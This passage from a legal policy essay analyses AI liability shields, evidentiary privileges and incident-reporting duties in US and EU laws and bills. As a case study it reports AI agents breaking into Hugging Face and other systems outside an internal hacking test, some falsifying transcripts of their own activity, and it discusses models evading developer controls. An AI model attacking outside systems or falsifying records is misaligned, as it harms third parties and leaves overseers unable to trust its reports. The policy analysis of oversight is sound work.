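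A drafter must also decide what happens to evidence that a regulator finds by following up a report. The FAA's ban on using derived information works partly because the FAA never sees the original reports. An AI regulator that read the water-plant report and then opened an investigation would find it hard to show that it found any evidence independently. Under a similar ban, a developer could send the regulator its entire archive and later argue that every incriminating document came from its own disclosure. A safer rule would stop the regulator from using the report, or the analysis prepared for the report, to prove a violation, but would let the regulator obtain and use the company's original records.

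## Limiting lawsuits in exchange for published safety information

A privilege makes the residents' case harder to prove, but they can still win. Some AI bills introduced since 2025 would go further and defeat or weaken such a claim if the developer had published certain safety documents or passed an outside assessment. No other safe harbour protects developers as much or limits the rights of the people they injure as much. Two older American laws contain similar bargains, one covering companies' financial forecasts and the other covering data breaches.

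### Protecting forecasts that carry warnings

In the early 1990s, a company that predicted strong sales and then missed its target could expect its shareholders to sue. Business groups argued that executives therefore said as little as possible about the future. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies two ways to defeat such a suit. A company can label a statement as a prediction and attach "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might make it wrong. The suit also fails if the shareholders cannot prove that whoever made the prediction actually knew it was false. Many courts treat the two defences as alternatives, so a company with good enough warnings may escape liability even for a forecast its executives did not believe.

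The Act does not stop the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, from bringing its own case. It also covers only statements about the future. The water-plant memo describes something the model can already do, and a company can't get protection for a present fact by labelling it a forecast. In 2015, a federal appeals court refused to protect a company whose warnings did not reflect what had already gone wrong (*In re Harman International Industries*). By the same reasoning, a developer that had read the memo should get no protection for a general warning that criminals might misuse its models.

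Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson found in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001) that more high-technology companies issued forecasts in the year after the Act passed, and that the increase was larger among companies at greater risk of a lawsuit. A booming stock market may explain part of the rise, but it explains the difference between higher-risk and lower-risk companies less well.

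Nelson and Pritchard found in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) that, while risk warnings were voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit listed more risks than other companies, revised them more from year to year and wrote more readably. The other companies caught up only after the SEC made the warnings compulsory in annual reports in 2005. Courts may have encouraged padding, since Cazier, McMullin and Treu found in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2021) that judges were less likely to fault longer, more standardised warnings.

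The safe harbour seems to have produced useful information mainly from companies that expected lawsuits. A developer that doubts anyone could trace an attack to its model would have little reason to write a good warning. A list of every conceivable risk is of little use to a regulator, so a drafter could limit such padding by protecting only what a developer has learned since its last report.

### Ohio's defence for companies with a security programme

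Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 protects companies from some lawsuits based on how they manage security, and does not require them to publish anything. When customers sue a company over poor security after hackers steal their personal information, the company has an affirmative defence if it followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The court also considers the company's size, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of security tools. When a framework changes, the company has a year to update its programme.

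Few court decisions on the defence have been published, so it is unclear how closely a programme must follow its framework. It is also unclear whether the Act has prevented any breaches. But Ohio could at least refer to frameworks that security specialists already used. NIST's AI framework covers how a company should organise its work on risk. It does not set a limit on a model's capabilities beyond which the company must stop selling it, so it leaves the water-plant developer's decision open.

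Connecticut passed a milder version in 2021. A company with a qualifying programme still owes compensation, but a court cannot add punitive damages unless the company was grossly negligent or its conduct was wilful or wanton. This could work well for early warnings, because a developer that responded properly to the memo would have less reason to fear punitive damages, while the residents could still claim for their losses.

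### The RISE Act

Senator Lummis's bill, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), grants immunity for an AI product's errors only when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. The water-plant residents would keep their claim because no professional was serving them when the attacker used the model.

To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before it releases the product, and keep them up to date. The first is a model card, which describes the sources of the training data, the tests, the results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as other companies' cards, so a card with little detail is enough if theirs all have little detail too. The second is a model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These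 include the hidden text a model receives before a user's question and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer may black out only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, the ways it fails and the uses it suits.

A developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material way the product fails. Suppose doctors use an AI product to check drug doses, and on 1 March its developer discovers that the product recommends overdoses for patients with kidney disease. The table shows what would happen if a patient then received an overdose.

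| What the developer does | Date of the overdose | Is the developer immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Has not yet updated its documents | 20 March | Yes, because the 30 days have not run out |
| Misses the deadline of 31 March | 10 April | No, if the missing update caused the overdose |
| Misses the deadline of 31 March | 10 April | Yes, if the doctor would have given the same dose anyway |
| Updates its documents on 30 March but does not fix the product | 10 April | Yes |

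In every row, the developer loses its immunity if it was reckless or committed wilful misconduct. A court might well find it reckless to keep selling a product that the developer knew recommended overdoses. But the bill rewards publication without requiring the developer to fix the product, withdraw it or tell a regulator. It relies on the recklessness exclusion to deal with a developer that publishes and does nothing else.

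This is less of a weakness than it sounds for a professional tool, because a doctor who reads the warning can check the dose, so the warning alone can remove much of the danger. Residents cannot secure the water plant, so publishing the memo would not help them in the same way, and it might help an attacker.

Lummis presents the bill as a division of responsibility. Her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" and that professionals remain ultimately responsible for their advice. A patient could therefore sue a careless doctor. But a doctor who had no reason to doubt the product on 20 March may not have been careless, and the patient might then recover nothing from either the doctor or the developer. The bill would also override state law on these claims, except for fraud,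 knowing misrepresentation and uses outside professional work.

Lummis intended the bill to take effect in December 2025, but PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 2081 (119th)*, still showed it in committee in June 2026.

### Illinois's shield for the largest disasters

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have protected developers of the largest AI models from liability for "critical harms". It applied to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing. A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to result from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

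An attacker who directed the model step by step against the water plant would probably fall outside both categories, so the residents could sue as usual. If the attacker released an AI agent to find its own way in, the agent's conduct might fall within one. With property damage below $1 billion, the developer could then owe compensation if 99 people were seriously hurt but nothing if 100 were. The bill created no compensation fund to replace the lost claims.

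The developer had to publish a safety and security protocol explaining how it tests for critical harms, which results would cause concern, how it protects the model from theft and how it would monitor the model after release. At release, it also had to publish a report summarising its test results and what it had done about the risks they revealed. It could redact proprietary information as well as trade secrets, a looser rule than the RISE Act's.

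The timing of these duties matters most for early warnings. The developer had to follow its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol had to describe how the developer would respond to dangers that appeared later, but the developer did not have to respond that way to keep its protection. The water-plant developer wrote its memo three months after release. If it had published the right documents at the start, only the exclusion for intentional or reckless harm would have given it a legal reason to act on the memo.

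Some developers could have avoided even the publication duties. These duties did not apply if the developer foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for these models or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. Under the bill, such a developer counts as having complied with the whole subsection, which also contains the exclusion for recklessness. A defendant could argue that it was therefore protected even if it had been reckless. The bill's sponsor probably did not intend this, and a court might reject the argument, but a drafter should put the exclusion in a separate clause.

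OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) called this a notable change for a company that had mostly resisted restrictive bills, and reported that critics found the measure unusually permissive. Other Illinois legislators wanted to make suing easier. The day after SB 3444 appeared, Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which set out claims against developers for defective design and inadequate warnings.

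SB 3444 never reached a final vote. The Illinois General Assembly's bill record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate returned it to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, which usually means that a bill has missed a deadline. That spring the legislature passed a different bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire outside auditors every year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that people cannot sue under that law. This protects developers much less than a liability shield would, because a law that creates no new right to sue can still leave ordinary negligence claims in place.

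### Ball's proposal for private certification

Both of those bills let a developer write its own documents. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed an outside check in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them regularly. In return, they would be protected from negligence and similar claims over their customers' misuse of their models.

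Ball's proposal is meant for cases like the water-plant attack. If the attacker was a customer and the developer held a certificate, the residents' claim would fail unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would cover only harm caused by someone's misuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, for example, there was no customer to blame, so a certificate should not have helped the company. Misuse will be harder to identify as people give AI agents more freedom. If a customer gives an agent a lawful task and the agent breaks into a water plant to complete it, a court would have to decide whether the customer misused the model or the model malfunctioned.

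Ball's system could reward a developer for acting on a warning, but only if the private body's standards required it. A yearly audit would not catch a developer that ignored a memo written the week after the auditors left. Developers might also choose the least demanding body. To address this, Ball would let the government revoke a negligent body's licence, and its other members would presumably lose their protection too. That would give careful developers a reason to avoid a lax body, if they believed the government would leave several large companies open to lawsuits at once.

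### How California's shield disappeared

California came closest to enacting such a system. In March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney put the proposal into SB 813, replacing the text of a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. The legal benefit shrank across the bill's later versions, which are collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version | Who would assess the AI system | Effect of a certificate or audit on a lawsuit |
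|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A private body designated by the attorney general | Certification is an affirmative defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | The same | Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A private body designated by a new state commission | None |
| June 2026 | Auditors using standards set by the commission | None |
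| Signed on 9 September 2026 | Auditors, some of them designated by a state agency as independent verification organisations | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The original defence was very broad. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, pointed out that the defence protected anyone who used a certified system as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified software for self-driving cars, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could not have recovered damages from the company or the developer without proving intentional misconduct. The committee also noted that the defence gave companies a reason not to examine a certified system, since their findings might be used to show intent.

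The private bodies would have required developers to disclose the risks they detected, and would have withdrawn certificates from systems that no longer met their standards. In principle, this rewarded developers for acting on risks as well as publishing them. But the defence depended on whether the system was certified when the injury happened. The water-plant developer could therefore keep its certificate and the defence by hiding the memo until someone found out, whereas telling its certifier might lose it both on the same day. A coalition of consumer and technology groups also complained that the defence would continue while a certifier was still withdrawing a certificate. A better rule would remove protection from a developer that concealed a danger, and keep it for a short fixed period for one that reported the danger and was dealing with it.

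At the April hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of reasonable care that applied only to developers. The presumption was weak because the residents would not have had to disprove reasonable care at the outset. They could have overcome it with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, and the memo alone might have been enough. A certified developer with no such memo would have benefited more, so this version also favoured companies that had not looked for risks.

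By January 2026 the presumption had gone too, although the fiscal note in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) still described it. TechNet, an industry association, now complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". But TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill even when it contained the full defence, partly because they wanted industry to have more say over the standards. Developers might therefore have rejected the system even if the legal protection had stayed.

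*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyses the June 2026 version of the bill. That version ruled out liability based solely on failing to meet a standard, but it did not yet give a company credit in court for an audit. The clause that gives this credit was added later that summer.

### What the signed law does in court

Under the final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone performed an audit to a standard identified under the law is relevant to a lawsuit over harm from AI but does not settle it. The law contains no immunity, defence or presumption. The developer can present the audit in court, and the people suing can still prove that the developer was careless. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, the provision's exact meaning is unclear, and courts may treat an audit as a mitigating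 factor.

The clause probably changes little in practice. California's trial lawyers told the Senate committee in 2025 that a company could already argue that it fulfilled its duty of care by meeting a good standard. The clause mainly saves the developer from having to argue that an audit is relevant.

The weakest version of SB 813 can also help the residents. It refers to a completed audit, whether or not the developer passed. Suppose an auditor had found that the model could break into water plants and recommended restricting that ability. A companion law, AB 1405, makes auditors list remedies for the deficiencies they find and keep their reports for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. SB 813 creates no evidentiary privilege, so the residents could demand the report. It would be good evidence of care if the developer had followed the recommendation, and evidence against the developer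 otherwise. This version therefore comes closer to rewarding action than the stronger ones did, although nobody seems to have designed it to do so.

The clause has two gaps that will matter to anyone who copies it. First, a developer might rely on an audit of its procedures that never tested the model. An earlier draft referred to an audit "on the system or model", but the final text drops those words, and the law elsewhere defines a covered audit as one that examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Second, the clause does not make clear which standards count. The state's Government Operations Agency must consider existing standards when it writes criteria for verification organisations, but the law does not specify which of those standards the agency has "identified" by considering them.

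No audit can have this effect until the agency acts. The law gives the agency until January 2028, but an executive order Governor Gavin Newsom issued on 18 September 2026 moved the main deadline up to 1 May 2027. Audits remain voluntary, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. The law doesn't address whether residents may cite the lack of an audit as a sign of carelessness.

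California no longer lets a company that developed, modified or used an AI system avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to GovBuddy's *AB 316*. The company can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, and an audit that found no sign of the danger might help its case.

### Whether these bargains are worth making

Supporters of a shield argue that uncertainty about liability holds back useful products. The RISE Act's findings attribute slower use of AI in medicine, law and finance to unclear liability. A developer that knew in advance which documents or tests would protect it could plan, buy insurance and release products sooner. The argument is most persuasive when the conditions for protection are simple. A court can easily check whether a company published a document on time, but may need a full trial to decide whether the company was reckless.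 A state shield offers limited certainty to a company that sells nationwide, since a court in another state may apply that state's law to an injury there.

Supporters also hope that a shield would help create standards. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, argued that expert bodies could adapt their standards as the technology changed, and that legal protection would give companies a reason to take part. Fathom had an interest in the outcome because it hoped to become one of the certifiers. A group of academics and civil society experts made a similar case to the Senate committee, saying that AI develops so quickly that traditional agencies struggle to regulate it.

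The same pace of change makes it risky to treat any standard as sufficient. The Judiciary Committee doubted that a certifier could anticipate every risk of a complex system and feared that certifiers competing for business would lower their standards. Even the Chamber of Commerce, whose members might have used the shield, found terms such as "heightened care" too vague. If neither side can tell what the standard requires, a certificate mostly shows that the developer satisfied its certifier. In the water-plant case, the earlier tests missed the ability, so a certifier relying on them would probably have approved the model.

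A third argument is that a shield would bring out information that developers would otherwise withhold. The RISE Act's model specification, for example, would show professionals instructions they cannot normally see. But a legislature can also require disclosure without offering a shield. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the California Assembly committee, even though it requires outside audits. They may have backed it because they expected a law like it anyway or preferred it to a stricter one. Still, their support weakens the claim that developers will accept scrutiny only in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

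Weil and Arnold, who wrote in their own names and not for the Institute for Law & AI, gave California's policy working group the most developed case against liability shields. They argue that liability grows with the harm and leaves each company to choose its own precautions. Courts also judge a company after the event, when they know more than a legislature could have known beforehand. A shield would give up these advantages and weaken the incentive to exceed the legal minimum.

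They think liability is most valuable for extreme risks and for harm to outsiders, because a stranger cannot negotiate a contract with the developer before an attack. They are more open to limits on lawsuits where injuries are common even when everyone takes proper care, as in healthcare. On this reasoning, the RISE Act is easier to defend than SB 3444 or Ball's proposal. A hospital can demand better terms from an AI company or buy from another one, but Ball's shield would remove the claims of people who can do neither, such as the residents of a town with a water plant.

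One reply is that the threat of a lawsuit deters catastrophes poorly, since a ruined company cannot pay for all the harm. That does reduce what society loses by giving up the claims. But a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could compensate many people before it ran out of money, and SB 3444 would have barred their claims once property damage reached $1 billion, which such a company could probably pay.

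The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, wants to expand developers' liability instead and has drafted a model bill for strict liability. Under such a law, the residents would not have to prove fault, so the memo would be less dangerous to write, though they could still use it to support a claim for punitive damages. A developer would also gain less by remaining ignorant, as Shavell's analysis of strict liability predicts.

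Strict liability would also give a legislature something to offer developers in exchange for safety information. Under today's negligence rules, a careful developer may already expect to win in court, so protection from lawsuits is worth most to careless developers. If strict liability were the default, the law could return a developer to the negligence standard when it promptly reported a danger and dealt with it. People harmed could still sue, but they would have to prove carelessness, and the developer's best defence would be its record of how it responded to the danger.

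## Deciding what must be disclosed, to whom and how soon

A law that rewards developers for promptly reporting dangers must specify which dangers count, whom to tell and how soon. Lawmakers have already answered these questions for mandatory reports. Drafters should start with those existing duties, because rewarding a developer for a report it must file anyway may produce no new information.

### What developers already have to report

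California's law on frontier models, *SB 53* (California Legislature), took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report each "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). As LawAI points out, most kinds of incident count only after someone has been hurt. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm is catastrophic at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls counts even without harm, but only if the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

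New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to file a report, while California's SB 53 usually gives them 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAISE Act and Illinois's law, SB 315, as frameworks inspired by SB 53, so weaknesses in California's approach could matter well beyond the state.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the European AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the Code of Practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

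Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026 and was out of session until after the midterm elections, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Two House bills contain detailed reporting duties. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in June. He called it an early-warning mechanism and thought a separate reporting bill might pass faster than a broad one, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the broader *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It would allow 72 hours for most reports, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, according to the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

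| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | What triggers a report | Recipient and deadline | Secrecy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Weight theft or loss of control that injures someone; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception by a model | Cal OES, 15 days; a public safety authority, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Exempt from public records requests | $1 million per violation |
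| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | "Serious incidents" | European AI Office, without undue delay | Authorities must protect trade secrets | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Unauthorised access to weights; loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception by a model | Department of Commerce, 72 hours; law enforcement, 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Confidential channel, but state attorneys general can ask to receive reports | $1 million per violation, for each day it continues |
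| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill, sent to committee in June | Attempts to evade control; weight theft; dangerous abilities; near misses | Department of Commerce, 7 days; sooner if serious harm is imminent | Exempt from freedom of information requests | $2 million per violation, for each day it continues |

Anthropic's draft bill would also make developers report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts still described it as an early, private draft in November. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. Three senators, John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, have drafted another bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

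The FRONTIER Act offers developers almost no protection in return for their reports. It forbids them to knowingly mislead the public in the report that accompanies a new model, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception doesn't cover incident reports, and it adds little even for model reports, since a company can hardly mislead knowingly and in good faith at the same time. Nothing in the bill stops regulators or plaintiffs from using an incident report against the developer. The bill gives immunity only to licensed outside evaluators, who would not be liable for a catastrophe unless an injured person proved wilful misconduct.

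Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act comes closer to a safe harbour, because it keeps a developer's report out of lawsuits and penalty proceedings against that developer. The protection applies even if the developer misses the seven-day deadline. A developer that reported six months late might pay a large penalty for the delay, but its report would still be kept out of lawsuits against it.

### When a compulsory report still needs a reward

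A developer may stay silent even when the law requires it to report. In the earlier example, reporting raised a developer's expected damages by $3 million, and the regulator had a 20% chance of discovering a violation on its own. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. If silence counted as one violation, the expected penalty would be $0.2 million, so a developer that cared only about money would stay silent.

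The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty changes that calculation. If a company unlawfully failed to report for 15 days, the maximum penalty would be $15 million, and a 20% chance of paying it would mean an expected cost of $3 million. After that, staying silent would cost more than reporting. A court might impose much less than the maximum, but a legislature can use daily penalties to compel companies to report without taking anything from injured people.

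A daily penalty works only if developers know what they have to report. If a duty is vague, a company can decide that an incident falls outside it and defend that decision later. A safe harbour may help in these cases, because an unsure developer could report without conceding that the law required it to.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly the next day and also told the European AI Office.

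Counted from 20 July, the FRONTIER Act's deadline would have fallen on 23 July, the European code's on 25 July, Moran's on 27 July and a 15-day deadline like California's on 4 August. OpenAI made its public statement before all of these dates, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. The longer delay came earlier, during the week when OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows or should reasonably believe, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may get more time than one that monitors them well.

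California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The hack had not injured anyone, but it was less clear whether it involved dangerous deception. LawAI notes that some agents falsified the transcripts of their own activity, but OpenAI would have had to decide whether this showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the internal model mainly responsible. The law applies only to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, and public information doesn't show whether this one did.

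Even if SB 53 had applied, Cal OES might have learned little. A developer's report has to include only the date, a brief description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers may amend their reports but do not have to. The public learned more from the detailed accounts that OpenAI and outside investigators published in August.

The European duty was harder to interpret. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its effects, such as death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. Only harm to property plausibly fitted the Hugging Face case, and LawAI explains that "property" seems to mean physical objects. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report. The European Commission's guidelines are broader and include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. One of their examples is a model copying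 itself out of a secure environment, which suggests that a breach can count whether the model is the attacker or the target. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission has said it will enforce the Act in line with them.

The Act also generally applies to models on the European market, and OpenAI said the main internal model was not intended for release. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, another model involved in the attack, had been released publicly on 9 July. The Act covers incidents to which a model contributes indirectly, so LawAI thinks Sol's involvement means the whole incident must be reported, including what the internal model did. An incident involving only unreleased models might not have to be reported.

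Both federal bills would probably have required a report. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt, although the bill doesn't define the term. Moran's bill covers a model's attempts to gain unauthorised access to other systems. It exempts behaviour that occurred only because of a test, if the model was not in general use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in general use. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so its lawyers could have tried to claim that exemption. That argument would have been hard to win, because the agents attacked a company outside the test.

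### The incidents OpenAI did not report

OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the European AI Office. That incident came two months before the Hugging Face attack, and a breach of an Australian government health portal followed in June. LawAI writes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported the portal breach. The public learned only later that the RubyGems and portal incidents were connected to OpenAI.

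If OpenAI knew about the RubyGems incident in May, the AI Office could have learned from an early report that the company's agents were acting against outsiders, while there was still time to ask what else the agents might do. If OpenAI discovered the incident only after July, better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter reporting duty.

The difference between the three cases fits Kaplow and Shavell's model, because Hugging Face had already gone public when OpenAI came forward. But the law may equally explain the difference. Sol's release gave the Hugging Face incident a clearer connection to the European market, and it is uncertain whether hundreds of malicious software packages count as a "serious" breach. A breach in Australia is also hard to fit within a definition that mainly covers physical harm and obligations under EU law. A safe harbour would have removed one reason for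 silence, but it would not have settled any of these legal questions.

### What developers can still keep to themselves

The table applies three of the texts to events at a developer whose model is large enough for each of them to cover.

| Event | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find that a model on sale can break into water plants, but nobody has used the ability | No report | No report | Report |
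| A criminal uses the model against a plant, and an alert operator stops the attack | No report | No report | Report as a near miss |
| A criminal directs the model in an attack that injures 20 residents | No report | No report | Report, because the attack reveals the ability |
| A thief copies the model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Report | Report |
| The developer loses control of the model, and nobody is hurt | No report, unless the model used dangerous deception | Report | Report, unless the exception for testing applies |

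The attack in the third row injures 20 residents, too few to count under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Both cover harm from a criminal's use of a model only when it reaches catastrophic scale. A developer that learned of the attack from the news could lawfully say nothing to the regulator about its model's part in it.

The first row is the water-plant memo. SB 53 requires developers to disclose some information about risks before anything goes wrong. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they publish a report on a new model. The water-plant developer published its report three months before its staff wrote the memo. Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally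 every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That duty does not cover customers' use of a model. LawAI adds that a developer can limit what it must send by assessing internal risks less thoroughly.

Europe comes closer to requiring disclosure of the memo. Signatories to the Code of Practice give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and must update it if new evidence materially undermines their reasons for considering those risks acceptable. The water-plant developer would have to decide whether one test result met that standard.

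Under the FRONTIER Act, the memo might reach the government through a licensed outside evaluator, which the largest developers would have to hire. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the evaluator would have seven days to tell the government. But the developer would have to give the evaluator internal records only on request, and the evaluator can't request a memo it doesn't know exists. A safe harbour could reward the developer for handing the memo over unasked.

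Moran's bill would make the memo compulsory but would not cover every warning. It applies only to models that the Department of Commerce designates, and its definition of a near miss excludes dangers that the developer's own safeguards stopped. If a filter blocked a serious attack after every other safeguard had failed, the developer could report nothing, even though rivals with weaker filters would benefit from knowing about the attack.

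A safe harbour could therefore add the most information about near misses, unreleased models, test results below a legal threshold, and dangerous abilities that nobody has yet misused. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports and asked what a laboratory would do if it found a new dangerous capability. A bill in Congress, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (House Science Committee), would create a voluntary programme at NIST for reporting flaws in AI systems. Legal protection could give developers a reason to use such a programme to report findings that no law requires them to disclose.

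### How California may extend its duty

These voluntary areas may shrink. In Executive Order N-9-26, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend changes to SB 53, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

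OpenAI, which once opposed SB 53, has also asked for a stronger law, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to the proposal quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack but not the water-plant memo, which records an ability and no such conduct.

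LawAI recommends much broader amendments. Its first priority is to make four kinds of event reportable whether or not they cause harm: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model circumventing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, and damage to critical infrastructure. Any death, serious injury or substantial property damage would also be reportable if a model materially contributed to it in one of the law's catastrophic-risk categories, such as weapons or autonomous cyberattacks. Developers would need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look.

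LawAI would apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would cover dangerous models that fall below the computing threshold, as more of them will when developers learn to train them with less computing power. Cal OES could add kinds of incident by regulation. It could also compel testimony, bring in outside experts and direct a developer to investigate particular questions. Developers would have to keep evidence of an incident for five years.

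The most important change for early warnings is a quarterly report on developing risks. It would include any conclusion that a model can already contribute to a catastrophe or probably will be able to. If a risk rose substantially above the last reported level, the developer would have 24 hours to tell Cal OES. The developer might then have to disclose the water-plant memo, depending on how much damage the model's ability could do.

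If California adopted all of this, a safe harbour limited to voluntary reports would cover little. The EPA's Audit Policy has the same problem with findings from compulsory monitoring. A drafter could avoid it by protecting any report that gives the regulator substantially more than the law requires. For example, a developer required to file a quarterly summary could qualify for protection by attaching the full test results.

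### Fixed events or the developer's judgement

LawAI prefers observable events as reporting triggers, such as someone copying the weights, because a developer can tell whether they have happened. Developers would find it much harder to judge whether a model's behaviour shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and two honest companies could reach different answers from the same evidence. A vague trigger also makes it easier for a reluctant company to avoid reporting.

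Requiring developers to report a fixed list of events has drawbacks too. Testers often try to make a model get around its controls, so a rule that made every successful attempt reportable could overwhelm Cal OES with routine test results. Both House bills exclude some behaviour that tests are designed to produce, but developers then have to judge what a test was for. A fixed list can also miss dangers that nobody foresaw when the legislature wrote it.

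To catch such dangers, LawAI would also require developers to report near misses and any other incident they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. Because this duty depends on what the developer believes, a company would not have to guess how a court might later rate the risk. But executives could try to avoid forming an opinion, for instance by leaving an engineer's warning unread. The law should therefore specify whose opinions count, including those of the staff who run the tests.

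Fixed events work well as triggers for a compulsory duty to disclose, because a developer can be penalised for failing to comply. A safe harbour can rely more on judgement. It could protect any report that the developer reasonably believed described a serious danger, even if the danger turned out to be minor or the law had not required a report. The developer would then not need to spend weeks asking lawyers whether the finding met a threshold.

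The regulator might receive too many trivial reports, as the EPA did with paperwork violations. The law could limit this by requiring each report to identify the model, describe the evidence and explain who might be harmed and how. Protection should cover only the danger described, so a developer that sent hundreds of vague warnings would gain nothing if one later proved loosely relevant to a disaster.

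### Setting the deadline

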